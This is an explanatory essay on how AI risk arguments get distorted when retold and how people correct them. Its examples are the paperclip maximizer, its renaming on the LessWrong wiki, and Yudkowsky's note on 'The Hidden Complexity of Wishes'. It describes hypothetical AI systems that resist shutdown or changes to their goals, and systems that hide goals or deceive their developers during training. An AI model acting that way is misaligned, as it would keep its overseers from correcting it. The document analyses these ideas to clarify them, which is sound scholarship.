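# Correcting Distorted Versions of AI Risk Arguments

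## What it means for an argument to drift and to be corrected

Researchers, philosophers and journalists have argued for decades about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous, and if so how. Many people know these arguments only second-hand, from a news story, a podcast or a post that reduces a forty-page paper to a sentence, and people change arguments as they retell them. Writers on both the worried and the sceptical side have tried to correct the retellings with clarifying notes, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), wikis and books.

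Suppose a researcher writes, "Unless its developers test for it, an AI system trained this way could learn to deceive them." A newsletter reports that an AI system trained this way could learn to deceive its developers. A podcast host who has read the newsletter but not the paper tells listeners that AI trained this way learns to deceive. One listener then posts that, according to researchers, AI will deceive us. Nobody lied, and each version is close to the one before, but the newsletter dropped the condition about testing and the podcast host dropped the word "could". A critic who answers the post by pointing to an honest AI system refutes a claim the researcher never made. Sceptics' claims get distorted in the same way. If someone writes that a catastrophe is unlikely before 2040, others may quote the sentence as ruling one out for good.

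*The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) examines why qualifiers are the first thing lost when ideas spread, using the case of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It ranks ways of spreading an idea by how much of the original they keep. When a body of connected ideas spreads, the message usually arrives without its context, and people come away with something similar but not the same. This differs from the children's game of telephone, where the message itself gets garbled. *You Get About Five Words*, an essay on the same problem, ties the loss to the size of the audience. A speaker who talks to one person for three hours every workday can get across about 4.3 million words of nuance in a year, while a message for a very large audience has room for about five. The essay warns at the start that its numbers are made up, so only the general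 claim that less nuance reaches larger audiences deserves any weight.

A *drifted version* of an argument is a retelling that adds a claim the source did not make or drops one that it did. A summary can leave out every example and footnote without drifting, but it drifts if it leaves out a condition on a claim, such as an "unless" clause.

A *clarification* is an author's later statement about what an earlier text meant. A *revision* is a change in what the author claims, whether or not the author announces it. The researcher would be clarifying if she added "I meant only systems that nobody had tested" and revising if she added "I now think testing would not help". Newsrooms draw related distinctions. According to iMediaEthics' *Globe & Mail on Difference Between Correction & Clarification*, the Canadian daily uses corrections for clear-cut mistakes and clarifications for wording that confused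 or misled readers. Deborah Dwyer, a newsroom consultant interviewed in Scolman's *Correcting the record*, separates corrections, for what a newsroom got wrong at the start, from updates, for what has changed since.

In practice the labels overlap. A 2020 copy of The Washington Post's corrections policy prescribes a "clarification" when the facts were right but the language was unclear, and allows the same label when "new reporting has shifted our account of an event". The second use is much closer to a revision. So a reader can't rely on a note's heading to tell what kind of note it is, and has to compare the claims.

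A *canonical restatement* is a text that someone offers as the authoritative statement of an argument, so that others can check retellings against it. A correction's *reach* is the share of people exposed to a drifted version who later see the correction. Its *effect* is how much it changes the beliefs of those who see it.

### Why a capable AI might pursue unwanted goals

Most of the arguments that people retell badly concern *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system that far outperforms humans in virtually every intellectual domain, not just one such as chess. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that advisers from more than 30 countries helped to guide, instead uses the word for a property of a system, and the relevant intentions can be those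 of developers, users or society as a whole. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a system is aligned simply because they are considering different people's intentions.

The problem exists because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until the system scores well. This can go wrong in two places.

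*Outer misalignment* is failure that occurs because the AI was given the wrong goal. For example, a developer who wants true answers might reward answers that human raters approve of. Those answers are usually true, but not always, so a system that becomes very good at winning approval can give false answers while doing exactly what its training rewarded.

*Inner misalignment* is a failure in which training produces an AI with a goal other than the one it was given. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an imaginary agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. The doors in every training maze happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and nothing in training favours the first goal over the second. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects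 that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem more narrowly than this summary does. In their definition, the problem arises only when the trained system is itself an "optimizer", a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of failures as "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", and their definitions do not require any internal search. Someone who treats the two sets of terms as interchangeable can easily attribute to an author a claim about the internal workings of AI systems that the author never made.

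The best-known explanation of why a wrong goal would be dangerous and not merely useless comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant system could still devote itself to counting grains of sand or, in the famous example, maximising the number of paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. An agent can do more for its goal next year if it still exists then, which gives it a reason to avoid being shut down even if it places no value on its own survival. If somebody altered its final goal, it would stop working towards the present one,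 so it also has a reason to resist the alteration. Combined with either kind of misalignment, the two theses lead to the worry that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal may have reasons to stop its makers from fixing it.

That argument has many qualifiers. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Instrumental convergence covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that potential partners can trust it to keep a bargain. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They report that experts disagree about whether outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. A retelling such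 as "superintelligent AI will fight to stay switched on" would still sound like Bostrom but would lose nearly all of these qualifiers.

### Four ways of correcting

The most direct correction is a note from the author, attached to the original text or published as a follow-up. Nobody is better placed to say what the author meant, but the note doesn't appear alongside the distorted version. Advice for journalists from the Online News Association discusses whether a correction should appear in the same place as the error, and a news site can at least do that because it controls the page with the mistake. The researcher in the example controls her paper but not the newsletter, the podcast or the post, and the people misled by these never opened the paper.

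A wiki entry or FAQ starts from the reader's question instead of the author's text. People can find it by searching, many people can improve it, and its editors can add an answer when a new misreading appears. But it mostly serves people who already suspect they are missing something. Its editors are often not the argument's authors, so the entry is another retelling that can drift. It can also change without notice. The Online News Association cites Margaret Sullivan's view, as public editor of the New York Times, that audiences deserve to know when a story has changed substantially, but wiki readers generally learn of a change only by checking the page's history.

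A standard text is a book, paper or report offered as the canonical restatement of an argument. Its main advantage is that critics and defenders can quote the same sentences. Where earlier statements of the argument disagree, the writer has to choose among them or replace them all, and so may revise the argument while claiming only to restate it. A standard text is also long, so most people will hear about it from somebody else.

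The remaining method, which requires nothing of the author, is for readers to check the source before repeating a claim and to state a view in terms its holder would accept before attacking it. This prevents new drifted versions but does not help people already misled by an old one. It can also cause drift, because a generous reader may improve an argument into one its author never held.

### How much a correction can achieve

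A rough model helps in comparing these methods:

share of the misled audience put right = reach × effect × share who remember

In this calculation, effect is the share of people seeing the correction who give up the false belief, and the last factor is the share of those people who still hold the corrected belief some months later. Suppose 100,000 people believed the post about deceptive AI. The researcher's correction reaches 5% of them (5,000) and persuades 40% of those (2,000), half of whom still hold the corrected belief months later. That leaves 1,000 people, or 1% of the original 100,000 (5% × 40% × 50%). All the figures here and in the table are invented.

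| Invented scenario | Reach | Effect | Share who remember | Put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Correction twice as persuasive | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Everyone who sees it believes and remembers it | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Ten times the reach | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so in that sense the three matter equally, but reach has the most room to grow. It could rise twentyfold from its starting value, while effect can rise at most two and a half times and memory can only double. As long as reach stays at 5%, even a flawless correction misses 95% of the misled audience. One extra percentage point of reach corrects 200 more people, compared with 25 for a point of effect and 20 for a point of memory. So an author with tiny reach should probably spend the next hour getting the correction to the podcast's listeners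 rather than polishing its wording, unless the extra reach takes a lot of money or effort, which the model ignores. At 90% reach, a point of effect is worth more than twice a point of reach.

Public-health researchers have long estimated impact by multiplying factors together. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a summary for health planners, traces the formula "impact equals reach times efficacy" to work from 1996. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) extended it to five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1 and then multiplied. One dimension is maintenance, which includes whether the effect on participants lasts six months or more. NCCMT cautions that nobody knows the precise relationship among the dimensions and that the framework has not been tested for validity or reliability. The psychologist William McGuire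 divided persuasion into twelve steps, which run from exposure through attention, comprehension and yielding to memory and action. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* explains that each step depends on success at all the earlier ones, so the weakest step limits the whole campaign.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one describes the people who remain after the previous step. An estimate of a correction's effect may come from volunteers who agreed to read it carefully, and may not hold for people who scroll past it. Those who see an author's correction are also likely to be the author's followers, who may have been the least misled in the first place. The model describes a single point in time, and it leaves out people who hear of the correction from a friend and people who come to believe the old post later. If another 1,000 people come to believe the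 post next month, there will be as many misled people as before.

### What the original has to supply

A correction can fail because of low reach or low effect. It can also fail because the argument has no single original version, a case the model cannot represent because "put right" implies that there is a right version to return to. To show that a retelling has drifted, a person needs an original with specific words, an author and a date. Some arguments developed over years of conversation and scattered posts, so a critic and a defender can each cite a real source and accuse the other of distortion.

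Even a single sentence from the source may not be enough to tell whether a restatement has drifted, because that sentence may be ambiguous. By "unless its developers test for it", the researcher may have meant any serious test, or only a test good enough to catch a system that is trying to hide something. Her claim is much more alarming on the second reading, since such a test might not exist. If a newsletter wrote "could learn to deceive its developers even if they test it", that wording would have drifted from her claim on the first reading but would be faithful to it on the second. If she later says she meant the second, readers learn something, but those who had understood the first did not misread her.

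The other difficulty is that the author's memory or view may have changed. An author who explains a ten-year-old text has spent ten years hearing objections to it and knows which reading held up best. She may sincerely remember having meant that reading. If she didn't, her published clarification is really a revision, and she may be less able than anyone else to notice. Evidence from the time is a better guide than her memory. It includes drafts, archived copies, her replies to early comments, and records of how the first readers understood her claim and whether she objected. Where that evidence contradicts the later statement, the statement is a revision even if its title calls it a clarification. Often no such evidence exists, and then nobody can tell whether the retelling misrepresents the original argument or the author's memory or view of it has changed.

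## The paperclip maximizer and its renaming on the LessWrong wiki

The paperclip maximizer is probably the most widely retold thought experiment about AI risk. In the best-known version, somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI gets better and better at this, resists being switched off, and eventually uses up everything within reach, including people, to make more paperclips. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), a trade article, tells roughly this story and credits it to Bostrom.

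Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), remembers a different story. He told it to the podcaster Sam Harris in a conversation transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Somebody had argued that humans should not constrain minds smarter than themselves, because anything those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function". A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the AI would try to get the highest score it could. The highest-scoring outcome might happen to involve a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

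In this version, nobody wants or asks for paperclips. The shapes are tiny because, if each one earns a point, making a gram of matter into billions of small shapes earns more points than making it into one large one. But the argument doesn't depend on their size. Yudkowsky told Harris that paperclips stand for something worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that even someone very open to strange forms of value would see no value in them.

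In a longer version that forum users have shared, Yudkowsky offers a guess at one way an AI's makers might lose control of its goal. They try to teach a research AI something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely. It learns which behaviour they reward and what they don't want to hear, so it seems to be doing well, and they make it more powerful. They shut down six unwanted goals they can see, but miss a seventh that is better hidden. The final goal might come from something as arbitrary as a counter that once recorded the AI's rewards.

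### Why the difference matters

The popular story is about outer misalignment, because the AI pursues a bad goal that its makers gave it. Yudkowsky's version is much closer to inner misalignment, since the makers may have chosen a good goal but the AI acquired a different one.

The two failures call for different remedies. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a man, John, and an AI, Mary. In the popular story, John asks for as many paperclips as Mary can get, and she takes him literally. He could have avoided the disaster by asking for ten. In the other story, more careful wording would not have helped. John asks for ten paperclips, or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary makes mountains of paperclips anyway because some quirk of her design and training left her liking them.

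The difference also affects which objections work. A sceptic may reasonably object that no serious laboratory would give the order in the popular story. Yudkowsky agrees, and told Harris that Google's staff would never be foolish enough to order paperclips from an AI they had built, and that the first general AI will come from a research laboratory rather than a paperclip factory. The objection therefore works against the popular story but does not address Yudkowsky's concern about control.

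Both stories rely on the orthogonality thesis, and both face the objection that a brilliant mind would not do anything so stupid. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky answers by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would keep harvesting food and doing science because starving or ignorant people make fewer. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well as those people. This argument supports the thesis, but neither establishes how likely anyone is to build such a mind.

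### What the editors changed

The thought experiment's entry on the wiki of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, was for years the closest thing to a canonical restatement. The old version, titled *Paperclip maximizer*, opened its description with "First described by Bostrom (2003)". The AI's goal was to maximise the number of paperclips in its collection. If it had only roughly human intelligence, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin manufacturing them.

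The edit history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, records how this changed. In the main edit, Raymond Arnold replaced "paperclip maximizer" with "squiggle maximizer" in the opening passages, changed the AI's goal from paperclips to "molecular squiggles", and deleted the sentence about collecting, buying and manufacturing. According to a historical note he added, many people had taken the story to be about an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips, and so about outer alignment, when "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". The stated origin also changed, from Bostrom alone to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003".

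Arnold then made a smaller edit, changing "The originally intended lesson was" to "Yudkowsky has since stated the originally intended lesson was". This is an improvement because it reports what Yudkowsky later said instead of asserting what the lesson originally was. The edit also removed the reference to conversations with Bostrom and named Yudkowsky as the first person to mention the idea, on the Extropians mailing list. Over the two edits, the credit went from Bostrom to both men, and then to Yudkowsky alone.

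The history does not date these edits, but a bibliography that lists the entry as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) has the old text and the old credit. The renamed LessWrong entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, was last edited on 5 April 2023, so Arnold probably renamed it in 2022 or early 2023.

That last edit, by Ryan Greenblatt, revised the entry's central claim by weakening it. The old entry stated that human values "don't spontaneously emerge" in a generic optimisation process, and that a future AI must have human values if it is not to destroy us. The new one states that such values "seem unlikely to" emerge, and that an AI with full power needs only something "sufficiently close" to them for most of the future's potential to survive. The historical note covers only the supposed misreading of paperclips, so a reader would have to open the edit history or the discussion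 page to learn of this change.

Arnold's correction also stopped near the top of the page. After the first sentence of the description, the word "squiggle" doesn't appear again in the body of the entry. The AI still improves its intelligence in order to accumulate paperclips, and it still might transform the earth and then space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", a phrase quoted from Bostrom's paper without naming him. Further down, a safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them. Readers who continue past the historical note therefore still get most of the old lesson, because that advice addresses a badly chosen goal and doesn't help much if training can produce a goal that nobody chose.

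The sites also have a second entry under the old name, *Paperclip maximizer*, in which Yudkowsky defines the AI by a utility function that rises in proportion to the number of paperclips and how long each one lasts. He explains why the AI would keep its goal and seek matter and energy, but not how it came to have that goal. He also refers readers to the LessWrong wiki's page on the subject. If he already thought people were drawing the wrong lesson, he did not say so in this entry, though it would have been a good place to do it.

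### Whether there was an original to return to

The historical note depends on the claim that an original version with this lesson existed. The earliest public mention anyone seems to have found is a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He was discussing hostile AIs, and wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any admirable qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to us only because of our "full moral architectures". In the message, he did not mention molecular shapes or explain how the AI got its goal.

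In the same year, Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used them to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He later warned that well-meaning programmers of a superintelligence could "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and that it could then start turning the earth into paperclip factories.

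Bostrom's second passage is most naturally read as being about outer misalignment. His abstract leaves it to the designers to specify the system's "original motivations", and he ends the paragraph by warning that we might get what we wish for. But his programmers make an unspecified mistake in designing the goal system, and such a mistake could in principle let the system acquire a goal nobody wrote down. They don't ask for paperclips, so the popular version, in which someone orders them, also goes beyond the 2003 paper.

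The factory story also appears in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of maximising paperclip manufacture and converts first the earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Yudkowsky told Harris that his idea had become "a little bit distorted in being whispered on" into the story of a factory AI, but anyone who learned that story from Bostrom's book and repeated it was retelling the book accurately.

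| Text | How the AI got its goal | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, March 2003 | No explanation | Paperclips |
| Bostrom's paper, 2003 | Programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system | Paperclips and paperclip factories |
| Yudkowsky's email, February 2004 | No explanation | Paperclips |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Somebody gives it to a factory's AI | Paperclips |
| Yudkowsky's account to Harris, 2018 | The makers fail to give it the goal they intended | Tiny molecular shapes |

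In a February 2004 email, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) discussed whether distant parts of one mind would come into conflict, using the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Keith Henson joked that the AI might think about what paperclips are for and switch to report covers. Yudkowsky answered that the purpose of paperclips wouldn't matter to a mind that only wants paperclips, and that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". Taken literally, the remark is a better fit for a builder whose AI pursues the goal he gave it than for one who loses control of his AI. But it was a quip in an argument about something else, so it deserves little weight.

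It is also unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. When Harris asked, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it "could still be Bostrom". Somebody had searched the archives of the list where the idea plausibly began and found that Yudkowsky was the first to mention paperclips there. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the example.

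A forum user later had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compile a chronology. According to it, Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message. But authors write conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom could have had the example before March. The chronology also wrongly dates the first discussion of paperclips on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started, to June 2004, when the exchange with Henson took place there in February. This error doesn't affect the order of the two 2003 texts, but it means the search missed at least one relevant message, so its failure to find anything before March 2003 is weak evidence that nothing exists. Yudkowsky believes an earlier message mentioned the molecular shapes, and according to the chronology he offered $200 in 2023 to anyone who could find it.

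If that message turns up, it could show that the historical note is right. Until then, the surviving texts neither confirm nor contradict his account of what he meant. They do show both men making a simpler point in 2003, that a very intelligent mind could want something worthless. In 2018 Yudkowsky still introduced the example as an answer to people who trusted a smarter mind to create something good. He told Harris that it is hard to get an AI "to have a particular goal set and keep that goal set" and act on it, which is a broader problem than inner misalignment. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" became established only with the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. By sorting a story from 2003 into one of these categories, the editors made the original look more definite than the record allows.

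### Whether the author's intention settles the meaning

Readers raised objections on the entry's discussion page. The best one is that a literal paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, is not a kind of squiggle maximizer. The two ideas have different implications, so one name can't simply replace the other. The commenter who raised this didn't dispute Yudkowsky's memory. The two may have started as one idea, but a phrase's origin doesn't determine what it means now. The commenter also granted that the new name might be a handy way to make people aware of squiggles.

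Another reader defended the popular version as a good story for newcomers, even though nobody expects it to come true literally, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips. Elsewhere on the forum, someone complained that the editors had refiled old posts about paperclip maximizers under the new name. Some of those posts really are about paperclips, and the wiki no longer had a proper account of the idea they discuss.

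The best defence of the new name is that "paperclip" misleads. People make paperclips on purpose, so a listener who hears of an AI making them assumes that somebody wanted some. Nobody orders molecular squiggles, so a listener who hears that term has to ask where the goal came from. The author's intention does matter when the story is used to describe his views. A critic who writes that Yudkowsky fears someone will order an AI to make paperclips is making a claim about Yudkowsky, and his own statements count heavily against it.

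This reply justifies having a new term and correcting people who attribute the popular story to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't justify taking the old term away from the old idea. A teacher who uses the factory story to explain badly chosen goals has nothing to correct, because the teacher is making no claim about anyone's intentions in 2003. The editors' choice of a single entry made a disagreement about labels look like the correction of an error. Two linked entries, one for each idea, with a dated account of who said what, would have met most of the objections.

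### How far the new name has travelled

The popular version of the paperclip maximizer was circulating by 2015. That year, Miessler's *The "Resource Exhaustion" AI Problem* retold a podcast interview with Bostrom as the story of a "toddler AI" that learns its purpose is to make paperclips, answers "Yes, master" and starts taking over. An online game in which the player runs an increasingly automated paperclip business later brought the factory version of the story to a large new audience. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* linked the game to what philosophers and futurists had written about runaway AI. In February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credited Bostrom and described an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips".

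The renaming does not seem to have changed this much. TDWI's article, published in May 2026, at least three years after the change, attributes to Bostrom a version in which the AI is "given a single goal". It also describes the AI using the atoms in human bodies, without malice. That detail is missing from Bostrom's 2003 paper and closely resembles a well-known line of Yudkowsky's, that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for you but has other uses for your atoms. A summary of an episode of The TED AI Show reverses the usual credit, naming Yudkowsky as the source of the thought experiment and Bostrom as someone who helped popularise it. One article and one podcast can't establish how rare the new name is in the press or in recent books, but they suggest that the credit for the idea and the lesson people draw from it spread separately.

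The new name seems little used, even on LessWrong. None of the about forty posts listed under the renamed entry has "squiggle" in its title, while five of those published since the entry's last edit have "paperclip" in theirs, including two from 2025. Titles are a crude measure, since a post can discuss squiggles under any title, but they show which word authors expect readers to recognise.

Some people accept the correction and keep using the story, but corrections can lose their qualifiers just as other retellings do. One introductory forum article used the paperclip story to explain badly chosen goals, and a commenter pasted in the wiki's historical note as a rebuttal. The author replied that the article already acknowledged the point and that the story was still useful for outer alignment. That seems a fair answer, but the article's acknowledgement stated as fact that the original was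 an inner alignment problem, omitting the words "Yudkowsky has since stated", which Arnold had gone back to add. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* makes the correction clearly without using the new name, but ends by claiming that nobody knows how to word a request for ten paperclips so that it doesn't end in a massacre, whereas Yudkowsky told Harris that controlling an AI's goal is technically difficult.

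### Using several examples

Another remedy suggested in forum discussion of the same misunderstanding is to vary the example instead of always using paperclips. Listeners can't tell which features of a single example matter, so with paperclips they may focus on the factory or on the fact that people buy paperclips. If a writer describes one AI that fills space with paperclips, another that fills it with tiny spirals of carbon and a third that builds endless pointless clocks, the incidental details differ and only the worthlessness of the products is common to all three. Misunderstandings of one example then tend to cancel misunderstandings of another.

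The suggestion is plausible, but it works only if the examples vary in the right respect. The LessWrong entry has long listed similar thought experiments, in which an AI tries to eliminate cancer, prove a mathematical conjecture or increase the number of smiles, all goals a person might well choose. A reader who looks for what they share with the paperclip story will conclude that it is about people choosing goals carelessly, which is the reading the historical note is meant to correct. Several examples also take longer to repeat than one, so a short retelling will probably keep only the most vivid.

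## Yudkowsky's note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

The argument over paperclips depends partly on an old message that nobody can find. Another of Yudkowsky's parables, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is online in full, but readers still disagree about what he was claiming in it. In May 2024 he added a note at the top to correct a reading he regarded as plainly false.

### The Outcome Pump

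Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother inside. The reader owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs, by whatever route the laws of physics allow. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user has to give it a scoring rule. The better an outcome scores, the less likely the pump is to reset time. The user holds up a photograph so the pump can identify the mother, then scores outcomes by her distance from the centre of the building.

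The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body high into the air, which scores very well. The pump also has a regret button and avoids almost any future in which the user presses it. The button fails as a safeguard because a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it, which also satisfies the rule. Banning explosions doesn't save the mother either, because she can fall from a second-storey window and break her neck.

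Each patch to the wish rules out one bad outcome and leaves others possible. The user wanted the mother alive, healthy and preferably not traumatised. People can say whether it would be all right for the family dog to die fetching help, or for the rescue to destroy every copy of a piece by Bach, but they can't list all such questions beforehand. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A full description of one person's judgments would be finite, because a brain is finite, but he expects it to be long. A genie that shared all of the user's values would be safe, and the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

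### The reading that spread and the note

By 2023, chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could respond sensibly to ordinary requests, and some readers took this as a refutation of the essay. They thought Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI would lack the common sense to know that someone who wants her mother out of a fire wants her out alive.

In the note, Yudkowsky complains that people were using the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have great trouble understanding or predicting human values. He writes that this "would obviously be false" and that the device in the story isn't an AI. He explains that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could work out for itself.

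The 2007 text supports Yudkowsky on the main point. The pump has no beliefs, so it can't misunderstand anything, and near the end he writes that a safe genie "must share the same values" as the person making the wish, which is a condition on its goals rather than its knowledge. One reviewer on LessWrong found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. The reviewer has a point, since Yudkowsky begins by sorting genies partly by intelligence, and in the note he places the essay within a larger argument about superintelligence. But this reading is compatible with his main point, because the parable can be about an AI's goals.

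Yudkowsky had explained himself at more length three months earlier, in a comment under the essay. He guessed that a system would need somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits of information in its preferences before people could safely give it great power. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and he took 13,333 as an example. He wrote that nothing in the essay ruled out the possibility that supplying them might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 answers. On this account, the essay is about how much information people have to put into the system and leaves open how hard that would be. Many admirers took a good deal more from it, since people have long cited it to explain why alignment is hard.

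### Three claims about one fire

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims. Suppose a powerful AI, rather than a pump, is in charge of the rescue.

| Claim | What it means in the fire | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: the AI understands human values | It can predict that you would be horrified by a rescue that killed your mother | It might lie or stay silent when you ask which plan is best |
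| Scoring: people can obtain a usable function that scores outcomes by those values | You describe ten possible rescues and get back ten scores that match your own judgment, in a form you could feed to another machine | The machine that carries out the rescue might be pursuing something else |
| Caring: the AI cares about human values | Left free to do anything, it carries out the best rescue because that is what it wants | It might still fail through lack of skill |

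The Outcome Pump makes it easy to miss the difference between scoring outcomes correctly and caring about them. The pump always brings about whatever scores well, so a user with a good enough scoring rule would have nothing left to worry about and wouldn't need to make the pump care. An AI whose goals come out of training offers no such guarantee, and someone could have a perfect scoring function while the AI did something else entirely. It is therefore natural to read the parable as being about scoring, even though Yudkowsky mainly wanted to show how many things an AI would have to care about.

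### What Barnett argued

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that MIRI had treated it as hard to obtain a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 seemed to Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, to come close to providing such a function, so he thought MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they had before. He agrees that they never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he doesn't argue that GPT-4 cares about those values.

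MIRI called this task the value identification problem, which Barnett quotes as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from the rest. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

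Soares's talk is the best of this evidence because he separates the two jobs. He said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in properly connecting the part of the system that picks actions to the result. These are roughly scoring and caring, and he listed both as work to be done. The 2016 fable is weaker evidence. Barnett offers his reading of it as an interpretation and encourages sceptical readers to check the transcript.

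MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, helps him less than he suggests. MIRI thought it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. But it also thought that an AI could perhaps learn values from examples, just as a system can learn to recognise cats even though nobody can program a rule for recognising them. MIRI therefore regarded learning values as an open problem. GPT-4, which learned from a vast amount of human text, is evidence that this was easier than MIRI feared, but MIRI hadn't said it was impossible.

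How good a scoring function GPT-4 provided is a separate question. Barnett argues that people could ask it ethical questions and usually get reasonable answers, and that it gave these answers openly rather than merely "knowing" them internally. He didn't think it had completely solved the problem. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay set the standard at the judgments "you would make", not those of a moral ideal, in response to the objection that matching an average human isn't good enough.

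A newsletter writer raised a better objection in the comments. GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people approve of, but a score has to be more exact the harder a powerful system tries to raise it. The pump, for example, selects from every possible future, including bizarre ones that no person has ever had to judge. A scorer that matches people's judgments about firemen and ladders may be badly wrong about those. GPT-4's sensible answers in ordinary conversation are therefore some evidence that scoring is feasible, but they don't show that the scores would stay accurate if a much more capable system tried to maximise them.

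### How MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that Barnett was missing a step in the argument. He wrote that getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and that it is harder and more dangerous when the thing is complicated than when it is a single bit. MIRI, he said, was not arguing that an AI would struggle to predict wishes because they are complex. His reply explains the role of the complexity of values in the argument, but it leaves Barnett's historical point about scoring largely unaffected.

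Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, conceding that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 this early, before it could match humans in general science ability. Bensinger called this "an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett also found a 2010 forum exchange in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's guess that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

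The timing matters because an AI that understands people only once it is powerful enough to overrun them can't help anyone align it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's explanation described the old worry as a paradox in which an AI has to understand before it can care, but an AI capable enough to understand would be lethal if it didn't care. In practice, AI began to understand people before it became that powerful, so developers can now train systems to care, although a system might satisfy the training by deceiving them instead. This seems to be a real change in the evidence, which the 2024 note doesn't address because it is about what the essay meant.

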